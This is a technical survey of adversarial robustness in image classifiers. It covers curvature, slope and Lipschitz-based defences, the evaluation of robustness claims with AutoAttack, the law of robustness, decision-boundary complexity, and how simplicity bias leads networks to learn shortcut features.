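All the methods below compete with adversarial training, which minimizes the worst loss an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta)\Big]$$

No pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Finding the true maximum of the loss within this limit is infeasible, so the standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps that raise the loss and moves every pixel back into its allowed range after each one. Each step requires another backward pass through the network, which makes adversarial training slow. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

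Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to know whether flattening explains the success of adversarial training or is only a by-product. They took ordinarily trained networks and penalized the curvature of the loss directly, without training on adversarial images. Their method, CURE, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the slope of the loss at the image, $\nabla\ell(x)$.
2. Move a short distance $h$ in a direction $z$ that shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
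3. Compute the slope again at the new point.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce $\ell(x) + \gamma\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

If the loss is a straight line along $z$, the two slopes are equal and the penalty is zero. The method uses this direction because the loss tends to curve most in directions close to the steepest one. Comparing slopes at two points also lets the method work on ReLU networks.

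On CIFAR-10, CURE raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from zero to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. For a WideResNet, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. Intervening on curvature thus achieved more than four fifths of the benefit of adversarial training, which is much better evidence that curvature affects robustness than a correlation across networks would be. However, the ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%, much as it did under adversarial training. The team suggests that the remaining gap in robust accuracy comes from effects beyond the quadratic approximation or from poorly chosen settings.

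Other methods penalize slopes. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) add the overall size of the network's table of slopes, the input-output Jacobian $J$. For a single image the loss is

$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_F$$

where $\lVert J\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared slopes. The motivation is a lower bound on the margin, valid if the scores are roughly linear near the image: the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, divided by $\sqrt2\,\lVert J\rVert_F$. The ordinary loss pushes the lead up while the penalty holds the slopes down. Related methods penalize the slope of the loss itself, or the differences between the slopes of the class scores.

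On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to fool the network rose from 1.2% to 3.4% of the image's norm, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. But these experiments used three fairly weak attacks. The adversarially trained network in the comparison was also hardly more robust than the undefended one, so outperforming it is weak evidence of robustness.

The idea did much better later. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image network, to minimize

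$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\lVert\nabla\ell(x)\rVert_1$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant that rescales the pixel values and the last factor is the sum of the absolute slopes. If the loss were a straight line, an attacker who can move every pixel by $\varepsilon$ could raise it by exactly $\varepsilon$ times that sum. On ImageNet, the penalized network kept 51.6% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, and an adversarially trained one kept 56.1%. At 1/255 the difference was less than half a point. Training took about 60% of the computation and used only unaltered images.

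How well the penalty worked depended heavily on the activation function. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs of a ResNet-50 with a smooth alternative, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. With ReLUs, ordinary accuracy collapsed and robust accuracy barely rose. They attribute the poor result with ReLUs to the sudden jumps in slope that ReLUs produce, which may explain why earlier attempts had disappointing results. The quadratic formula suggests another reason to prefer smooth units, since a low slope at the image gives little protection if the slope can rise sharply nearby.

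Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, control slope and curvature together. They measure how far the loss departs from a straight-line prediction anywhere within the attacker's reach:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x) = \max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\big|$$

The change in loss that an attack $\delta$ causes can't exceed $|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)| + \gamma$. In the example with $g = c = 1$ and $v = 4$, a step of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.5 through the slope and by another $\tfrac12\cdot4\cdot0.25 = 0.5$ through the curvature, which is just enough to flip the answer. The training loss penalizes both parts:

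$$\ell(x) + \lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x) + \mu\,|\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)|$$

At each training step, the algorithm starts from a random perturbation, takes a few gradient steps towards the point where the straight-line prediction is worst, and uses the resulting perturbation as $\delta$ in both penalties.

On CIFAR-10, this gave 52.8% robust accuracy under the team's strongest attack, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training and 45.5% for their own version of CURE. On ImageNet at 4/255, it gave 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. The ImageNet figures come from a weaker attack and only 1,000 images. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where every method had less than 8% robust accuracy.

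Qin and colleagues reached 44.5% even with $\mu$ set to zero, so that only departures from linearity count. This doesn't quite prove that curvature alone matters, because they also show that with the usual loss a small $\gamma$ forces the slope term to be small too, as long as a quadratic approximation is good and the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability. The same link probably contributes to CURE's success. These experiments support the claim that a gently changing loss makes a network more robust, but they don't settle how much of the benefit comes from curvature and how much from slope.

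### Limits on the slope everywhere

All of these penalties act near the training images, and none of them comes with a guarantee. A Lipschitz constraint limits the slope everywhere. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs,

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

If $f_i$ is the winning score and $f_j$ its strongest rival, no change shorter than

$$C(x) = \frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

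can alter the answer. The $\sqrt2$ allows for the winner falling while the rival rises. With $L = 1$ and a lead of 0.5, the guaranteed radius, or certificate, is 0.35. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies $L$ by ten, so this trick cannot inflate the certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, stress that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, and a wrong answer can be stable too.

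A Lipschitz constraint does not require a simple boundary. The earlier classifier with the score $0.01\sin(100x)$ is 1-Lipschitz despite its many boundary points. Its certified radii are valid but never exceed 0.01, because the score never does. Large certified radii do restrict the boundary, since it cannot pass inside the certified ball around any input.

Working out $L$ exactly for a trained network is hard. An easy upper limit is the product of the layers' own constants, where each layer's constant is the most that its weight matrix $W$ can stretch any vector. In an ordinary network this product is usually far too large to be useful. An early remedy, Parseval regularization, adds the penalty

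$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert W^\top W - I\rVert_F^2$$

for each layer, which is zero only when $W$ leaves all lengths unchanged. In practice training gets close to zero but not all the way. Ten layers that each stretch by a factor of 1.1 still multiply to 2.6, which cuts every certificate by more than half. Newer designs therefore build each $W$ by a formula that always produces a length-preserving matrix, or restrict the training steps so that they never leave the set of such matrices. The training loss must also reward large leads between the scores, because otherwise the certificates are valid but close to zero.

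### How a defence can spoil the attack

Most attacks follow the slope of the loss uphill, so a defence can score well by making the slope useless without moving the boundary. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways this happens: the slope can be missing or numerically wrong, it can vary at random, or it can explode or vanish. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) surveyed nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects.

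Adversarial training can fail when the loss surface becomes sharply curved near the training images. Qin and colleagues trained networks with only one or two PGD steps, and the networks reached about 84% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under a strong attack. The loss surface had become so irregular that the short attacks used in training missed perturbations that the stronger attack found. Robust accuracy was 45.9% with four steps and 46.1% with sixteen. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) is among the later papers that used linearity penalties to prevent this kind of collapse in low-compute adversarial training.

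Large scores can also hide the slope. For the logarithmic loss, the slope with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla\ell = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, $p_i$ its probability, and $y$ the correct class. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 20. Multiply both scores by ten and the lead is 200, so the other class has a probability of about $10^{-87}$. A computer working in ordinary single precision rounds this to zero, and with it the entire slope. The attacker sees a perfectly level surface even though the boundary hasn't moved.

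Croce and Hein (2020) found a real case of this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. One CIFAR-10 network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 79.7% under an attack based on the logarithmic loss, but their full set of attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

That set, AutoAttack, became a standard test. It combines two improved versions of PGD, a search for the nearest boundary point, and a random search that uses no slopes. One of the PGD versions replaces the logarithmic loss with a ratio of score differences that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, and in all but one case the robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. In 13 cases the drop was more than 10 percentage points, and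 the robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.9%.

The defences based on smoothness held up well:

| Defence on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Originally reported | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature penalty (CURE), ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 33.7% |
| Curvature penalty (CURE), WideResNet | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Local linearity penalty | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |

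Networks trained with the curvature penalty lost about as much accuracy to stronger attacks as adversarially trained networks did, and those trained with the local linearity penalty lost none. We would expect this because, if the loss is nearly linear within the attacker's reach, its slope at the image points to the worst change. A simple attack can then find that change, and a stronger one does little more damage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw the same pattern in adversarially trained networks. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, a one-step attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 38.0%, and a 20-step attack reduced it to 0.2%. After further training on adversarial images, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

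A low slope or a failed attack does not by itself prove that a model is robust. Researchers often check a defence for five warning signs of misleading slopes, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still appear robust because its slopes are misleading.

### Smoothness-based and certified defences in 2025 and 2026

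The ImageNet result of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues holds under AutoAttack, so a plain slope penalty is now a serious alternative to adversarial training that needs less compute but is still slightly less robust. Work on curvature continues mostly at a smaller scale. In *The Curvature Rate λ*, Poschl (2025) penalizes how fast successive derivatives grow and reports flatter functions and better-calibrated confidence on a toy dataset and MNIST. Those tests are too small to show whether the method could compete with adversarial training.

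Certified defences have grown the most. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with up to two billion parameters, many times larger than most earlier Lipschitz networks. Every layer either preserves or reduces the distance between two inputs. The layers consist of length-preserving matrices, shifts of features to neighbouring positions, and an absolute value applied to some features. The training algorithm keeps the matrices length-preserving by moving only along the set of such matrices and periodically correcting for rounding.

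Their largest networks certify 41.2% of ImageNet test images as both correct and stable within a radius of 36/255, and 22.4% within a radius of 1. The best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2% at a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, with extra synthetic training images, the certified accuracy is 81.7% at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. Accuracy on ImageNet kept rising with network size, so the method has probably not reached its limit.

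These figures are not directly comparable with the AutoAttack results, because the certified radii limit the total length of the change, while the attacks above limit the change to each pixel value separately. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by 8/255, the total length is about 1.74, twelve times the smaller certified radius. A certificate also holds against every possible attack within its radius, whereas a stronger attack than AutoAttack could lower the measured robust accuracy.

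Certified networks are still much less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks. The two-billion-parameter network certified at 36/255 classifies 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and the one certified at radius 1 classifies 41.0%. An ordinary Swin Transformer gets about 84%, and the version with a slope penalty gets 78%.

Randomized smoothing, another way to certify robustness, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that this averaging lowers the curvature of the loss. The method works with any network, but it needs many forward passes per image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

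*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies Lipschitz certificates to networks that label every pixel rather than the whole image. Transformers are harder to certify because their attention layers multiply the input by a function of itself, so the slope can grow without limit as the input grows. Some researchers have replaced these layers with Lipschitz substitutes, but as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

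## Why robustness can require a more complicated boundary

Penalizing curvature near the training images makes a network more robust to adversarial perturbations, but the most robust boundary is not always the one with the fewest pieces. For example, suppose class A has points at (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 2), and class B has points at (−0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 3). The vertical line $x = 0$ separates the classes and gives every point a margin of 0.1. No straight line gives every point a larger margin, because the segment joining the A points is only 0.2 from the segment joining the B points.

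Another classifier uses only the vertical coordinate. It cuts the plane at heights 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 and labels the four strips A, B, A, B from the bottom up. Every point is 0.5 from this boundary, five times as far as before. This is nearly the best possible margin. The closest A and B points are 1.02 apart, so no classifier can give both a margin above 0.51.

The three cuts are more robust than the vertical line to small pushes, but not to every change. The vertical line correctly classifies a new A point at (0.1, 4), but the strips don't. If the horizontal positions swap, with the A points moving to $x = -0.1$ and the B points to $x = 0.1$, the line misclassifies every point, while the strips still classify them all correctly.

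### Tasks that defeat every simple classifier

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) suggests that robust networks may be hard to train because the usual classifiers are too simple. In the paper's first construction, each input has $n$ coordinates and a label $y$ that is +1 or −1. Each coordinate independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. A linear classifier that adds up the coordinates is almost always right when $n$ is large. With 100,000 coordinates, the sum averages 2,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 316.

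An attacker who can move every coordinate by 0.5 can shift that sum by 50,000, so the classifier fails on almost every input. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the sum by only about 90. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding completely removes the attack's effect.

No linear classifier can match this, because Nakkiran's proof implies that every one has an error of at least about 11% under this attack. A linear classifier that uses a single coordinate withstands the attack, but it is right only 51% of the time.

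How complicated the rounding classifier is depends on whether we count the pieces of its boundary or measure the length of its description. With three coordinates, the plain sum's boundary is a single plane, while the rounded sum's boundary is made of six quarter-planes meeting at right angles. With 101 coordinates, the rounded sum's boundary has about $10^{31}$ pieces. But the rounded sum's description is barely longer than the plain sum's, since it only adds the instruction to round first.

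Nakkiran's second construction needs a classifier that is complex in a stronger sense. Let $z$ be a string of $n$ bits and $g(z)$ a yes-or-no function that no program can predict noticeably better than guessing without exponential running time. The input consists of $z$ and one extra number, which is $\varepsilon$ if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An ordinary classifier can read the answer from the extra number. An attacker who can change each number by $\varepsilon$ can make the extra number useless, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from $z$. Nakkiran concedes that such data are unlikely to occur in nature. The two constructions prove that robustness can require complexity, but they are not evidence that it does for photographs.

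*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result for data much like the four points above. The inputs lie in small discs around points with whole-number coordinates, and each disc's label depends on whether its centre's coordinates add up to an even or an odd number. Only the discs along a diagonal staircase are kept, so a straight line can separate the classes. Every such line is vulnerable to some attacks that a rule based on the nearest grid point withstands. The theorem guarantees only that the line's adversarial error is at least 0.05%, so it shows that the problem exists but not that it is large.

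Sanyal and colleagues also warn that a boundary can look complicated without being statistically complicated. The usual statistical measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Their grid-based rules have a slightly lower VC dimension than straight lines do.

### Evidence from trained networks

Sanyal and colleagues trained three small ReLU networks on coloured blobs in a plane and compared them with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training point. The networks had visibly simpler boundaries than the rule and were less robust. This evidence consists of pictures, with no count of the boundaries' pieces. On the grid data, adversarial training produced both the most complicated boundary and the largest margins.

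They also made the boundary more complicated without adversarial training, by giving each disc its own class during training and merging the classes afterwards. The network then had to separate discs that shared an original label, and its margins were larger than with ordinary training. They tried the same idea on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes form broader groups. A ResNet-50 trained on the hundred classes had a lower adversarial error on the groups than one trained on the groups directly. Finer labels probably also teach a network different features, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary's shape.

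Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, calculate how strong an attack on real images must be before a more complicated boundary becomes necessary. They start from a training image $x'$ and its $d$ nearest neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_d$ in another class, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. A flat boundary can separate one point from $d$ others unless the points line up in a special way. They then measure how far $x'$ is from the nearest weighted average of those neighbours:

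$$r' = \min_w \Big\lVert x' - \sum_i w_i x_i \Big\rVert, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If an attacker moves $x'$ this far, it lies among the images of the other class, and no flat boundary can separate it from all of them. Kienitz and colleagues compare the smallest $r'$ in the dataset, $R^*$, with $R/2$, where $R$ is the distance between the two closest images of different classes. An attack stronger than $R/2$ could turn both of those images into the same image, so no classifier could get both right.

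In the four-point example, the A point at (0.1, 2) is 0.2 from the segment between the B points, so $R^*$ is 0.2, while $R/2$ is 0.51. But a straight line fails against pushes of more than 0.1, because the attacker can move the B points too. A more complicated boundary is certainly necessary for pushes larger than $R^*$, but it can also be necessary for smaller ones.

| Dataset | $R^*$ | $R/2$ |
|---|---|---|
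| CIFAR-10 | 0.578 | 1.375 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.255 | 0.788 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.906 | 0.799 |
| MNIST | 1.654 | 1.199 |

Only CIFAR-10 and SVHN have an $R^*$ below $R/2$. (Kienitz and colleagues elsewhere give SVHN an $R^*$ of 0.525, which is still below $R/2$.) For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the calculation gives no reason to expect that robustness needs a more complicated boundary. Even on CIFAR-10, $R^*$ depends on the worst-case image in the dataset. Of the 450,000 possible pairings of a training image with one of the other nine classes, only 132 have an $r'$ below $R/2$.

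The weighted averages for those 132 pairs are mostly blurs with no recognizable object. Training a network to give a blur a definite class amounts to training it on wrong labels, so Kienitz and colleagues also treat $R^*$ as an upper limit on useful attack strength.

Kienitz and colleagues then tested 13 published robust networks on the 132 blurs, along with copies of the same architectures retrained in the ordinary way. The robust networks usually gave a blur the same class as the image it came from. In one pair, the robust network did so 94% of the time and the ordinary one 50%. They conclude that robust networks have more complicated boundaries, but this evidence is indirect, because any network with a large margin around an image gives nearby inputs the same class. The conclusion also requires the network to classify the 3,072 neighbours correctly, and adversarially trained networks often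 misclassify some of their training images.

### The law of robustness

A boundary can also be intricate just because some training labels are wrong. To fit a mislabelled image, a network has to surround it with a small region of the wrong class, which leaves any correctly labelled images nearby close to the boundary. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one missed 997, of which 994 were among the randomized labels. But the randomization must have made about 8,100 labels wrong, so even the adversarially trained network fitted most of the wrong labels.

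Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes a very large model. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and its average squared error is lower than the noise variance $\sigma^2$ by at least $\epsilon$. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope anywhere) satisfies

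$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

MNIST has 60,000 training images ($n$) with 784 pixels each ($d$). By this formula, a model with 60,000 parameters must be about 28 times as steep at its steepest point as a model with 47 million parameters ($nd$) might be. About $n$ parameters are normally enough to fit $n$ labels, so a smooth fit takes roughly $d$ times as many.

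The theorem has three assumptions. The labels must contain some noise. The parameters must not be astronomically large, and a small change to them must change the function only slightly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function whose slope never exceeds $L$ stays close to its average value on almost all inputs:

$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

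The constant $c$ depends on the data distribution. Uniform data on a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition, as do suitably scaled Gaussian data.

The main idea of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1.

1. Pick one function with slope at most $L$ before seeing the data. It can't be close to its average both where it outputs +1 and where it outputs −1, so one of those two sets of inputs has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
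2. To fit the data, the function needs many of the $n$ examples to fall in that unlikely set. The probability of this is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions. The probability that any of them fits is therefore at most about $e^{p-nd/L^2}$, which is negligible unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that about $nd$ parameters can be enough. On a high-dimensional sphere, random points are nearly always far apart, so a function can place a gentle bump of the right height on each training point. Storing the points and their labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers. This function has a low slope everywhere but has one bump for each training example.

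The law concerns the size of the model, not the complexity of its boundary. It implies that a small model can't be smooth if it fits the noise, but not that a large model's smooth function must have more pieces than a small model's steep one. The law also doesn't apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise, for example because training was stopped early.

Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier adversarial training experiments on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. With an effective dimension of 15 to 150 instead of the 784 pixels, the law predicts one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet they predict 10 to 100 billion, and they suggest that robust ImageNet networks may not have existed in 2021 because the networks were too small. They call all this highly speculative. The ImageNet figure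 assumes an effective dimension in the thousands, but they also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to around 600 million parameters, about the size of some robust networks that already existed.

The Lipschitz constant is also a poor guide to the boundary, because one steep spot far from any data can determine it and it changes when the scores are rescaled. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) use the average margin instead. They prove that, in high dimensions, the average margin of a classifier that fits noisy labels is at most $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, up to constants. A large average margin therefore again requires about $nd$ parameters. They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of the training labels. Wider networks had larger average margins, though the gains eventually levelled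 off. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, so they are weak evidence about modern image classifiers.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions, sometimes at the expense of a much weaker bound. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes the limit on parameter size for two-layer networks. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a version for any bounded data, but there the slope has to grow only like $n^{1/d}$. For MNIST that is 1.01, which is hardly a constraint. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) allows data with heavier tails. For models much larger than the dataset, its bound requires only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters for a smooth fit, which for MNIST is 1.7 million instead of 47 million.

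The law also concerns training error, while anyone deploying a model cares about robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) links the two for arbitrary data, but its basic result again has the weak $n^{1/d}$ growth. Size doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a proof that random-feature models stay non-robust however many parameters they have.

### Flat near the data, intricate elsewhere

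Paiton and colleagues and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues both found that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter, which seems to conflict with the idea that robust boundaries are more complicated. The four points show how both can be true:

| | Line $x = 0$ | Three horizontal cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of every point | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Curvature | 0 | 0 |
| Flat pieces | 1 | 3 |
| Average regions between two data points | 1.67 | 2.67 |

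The last row uses a measure from *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It is the number of separate stretches of constant prediction along a straight line between two random training points, averaged over many pairs. Margin and curvature describe the boundary near particular points, so they don't show how many other pieces it has. Region counts cover the space between data points but don't measure how close the boundary comes to any of them.

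Li and colleagues trained three kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Within each kind, the region count had a correlation of 0.98 with the gap between training and test accuracy, so networks with fewer regions had smaller gaps. This is strong evidence that simpler boundaries are associated with good in-distribution accuracy. The association may not hold for adversarial perturbations, since in the four-point example the more robust classifier has the higher region count.

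Other studies count the linear pieces of the whole network function instead of those of the boundary. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) count these pieces exactly along a line by finding every point where a ReLU switches on or off. Networks trained with DiffAI, a certified defence, were much closer to linear around test images than ordinarily trained networks. Sampling can miss structure away from the data. In a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, the exact method found a stretch of "strong left" advice inside a "weak left" region that a grid of sampled points had missed.

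*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) follows networks through very long training and reports that as robustness rose, the learned function became less linear around the decision boundary and more linear around data points far from it. This fits the idea of a function that is simple near the data and complicated elsewhere. It doesn't show that the boundary itself became more complicated, because the network's scores can change abruptly across a flat boundary.

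No published study seems to have measured both curvature near the data and region counts between data points on the same ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Paiton and colleagues come closest, because besides distance and curvature they recorded which wrong classes lay across the boundary in the 50 directions around each image. After adversarial training, the wrong classes were more varied for eight of the ten kinds of image, all but birds and ships. This could mean that more regions meet around each image. It could also be a side effect of the larger margins, since a search that goes farther to reach the boundary may come across more classes.

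## How a preference for simple functions selects features

In the four-point example, the vertical line and the three horizontal cuts both classify every training point correctly, so which one the model learns depends on the training procedure. Ordinary training tends to find the line on data of this kind, even though the line has a smaller margin.

This preference does the most harm when the simple boundary uses a shortcut feature. Suppose most photographs of water birds in a training set show water in the background, and most photographs of land birds do not. A network can then separate the birds by background with a fairly simple boundary, and it will score well on new photographs from the same source. But it will classify a duck in a field as a land bird. Making the boundary flatter would not fix this, because the boundary would still use the background.

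### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by its number of linear pieces, and they built datasets in which they knew that number for every feature. In a linear feature, one class takes values between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a five-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. One dataset has one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. A network that used all 50 could have a margin roughly seven times as large as one that used a single feature, because the margin grows with the square root of the number of features.

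Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network uses by scrambling them, which means replacing a feature's value in each test example with its value from another example drawn at random. This keeps the overall distribution of the feature's values but removes its relationship to the label. Scrambling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all 49 others had no effect on the networks' answers and almost none on the scores used to choose them. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one.

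The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with the slabs when the team deleted the linear feature and trained on the same number of examples. The preference for the linear feature held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and neither weight decay nor dropout removed it.

The image version of the experiment joins a handwritten MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every picture in one class pairs a zero with a car, and every picture in the other pairs a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy after training on 50,000 of these pictures. Scrambling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs had essentially no effect. Yet the photographs carry nearly as much information about the class as the digits do. GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, distinguished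 cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A network like this gives a confident answer to a zero joined to a truck, although half of the picture is evidence against it. Monitoring the network's output scores would therefore not reveal a distribution shift in the photographs. The network is also easy to attack. Shah and colleagues computed a single small perturbation that fools a network on most pictures, and 99.3% of it fell on the digit.

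A harsher test made the simple, linear feature unreliable. In 10% of the examples, its value was near zero and unrelated to the label, which limited its accuracy to 95%. The other features, with seven slabs each, still predicted the label perfectly. Six fully connected networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on test data, and scrambling the noisy feature reduced them to chance. They also fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training labels, more than the 95% that the noisy feature allows, so they must have memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning the slabs that would have classified them correctly.

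Two common remedies failed. An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several independently trained networks, made somewhat better predictions but still used only the simplest feature, because every member had learned the same one. Adversarial training increased the margin by combining several simple features, but the networks still used none of the complex ones. Sanyal and colleagues, however, found that adversarial training produced the most complicated boundary of all on their grid data. It is unclear whether the difference comes from the number of dimensions, which was two in their data and 50 in Shah and colleagues', or from the strength of the attacks.

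These datasets are deliberately extreme. Photographs rarely contain one feature that is both trivial and perfectly predictive, and Shah and colleagues' suggestion that real shortcuts are simple is a hypothesis that goes beyond their results. Some evidence from more natural images supports it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that when the label depends on texture, networks learn from a few low-frequency components even though the many high-frequency ones predict better.

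### Why the complex feature falls behind

The simple feature gets its lead early in training, when a weight grows roughly in proportion to the average product of the label (+1 or −1) and the feature it multiplies. For a linear feature that always equals the label, this product is 1 for every example, so every example moves the weight in the same direction. A three-slab feature might instead be 0 for one class and either −1 or +1, equally often, for the other. The product is then 0 for the first class and averages to 0 for the second, so the weight barely moves even though the feature predicts the label perfectly.

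Shah and colleagues prove that a network can still rely mainly on the simpler feature at the end of training. They consider a network with one hidden layer and data with $d$ features: one linear, one three-slab, and the rest noise. After training, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly, and its weights on the linear feature are about $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab feature. This is true even if the classes lie much closer together along the linear feature than along the slab feature, so the network can learn a simpler boundary with a smaller margin than the slab feature would allow.

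In that theorem the simple feature always predicts the label correctly, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a shortcut that sometimes fails. Each input has $d$ coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they are equal. No single flat boundary can compute this rule. The third coordinate is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction $q$ of the examples. The product of the label and either of the first two coordinates averages zero, while the product of the label and the third averages $1-2q$, which is 0.8 when $q = 0.1$.

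They follow a two-layer ReLU network through training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with fresh examples at every step:

1. Within a few steps, the shortcut weight of every unit takes the sign that makes it useful.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar percentage rate, but they begin with a handicap of about $\sqrt d$.
3. Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, those examples almost stop influencing training. An example's pull on the weights is proportional to $1/(1+e^{\gamma})$, where $\gamma$ is the score in favour of the correct answer. The pull is 0.5 at $\gamma=0$ and 0.007 at $\gamma=5$. With so little pull left, the XOR weights hardly grow.

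By the theorem, as $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to zero on the exceptions. The number of training examples would be enough, up to logarithmic factors, for the network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The proof requires exceptions to become rarer as $d$ grows, with $q$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$. The result therefore covers nearly perfect shortcuts, but not those with a fixed fraction of exceptions.

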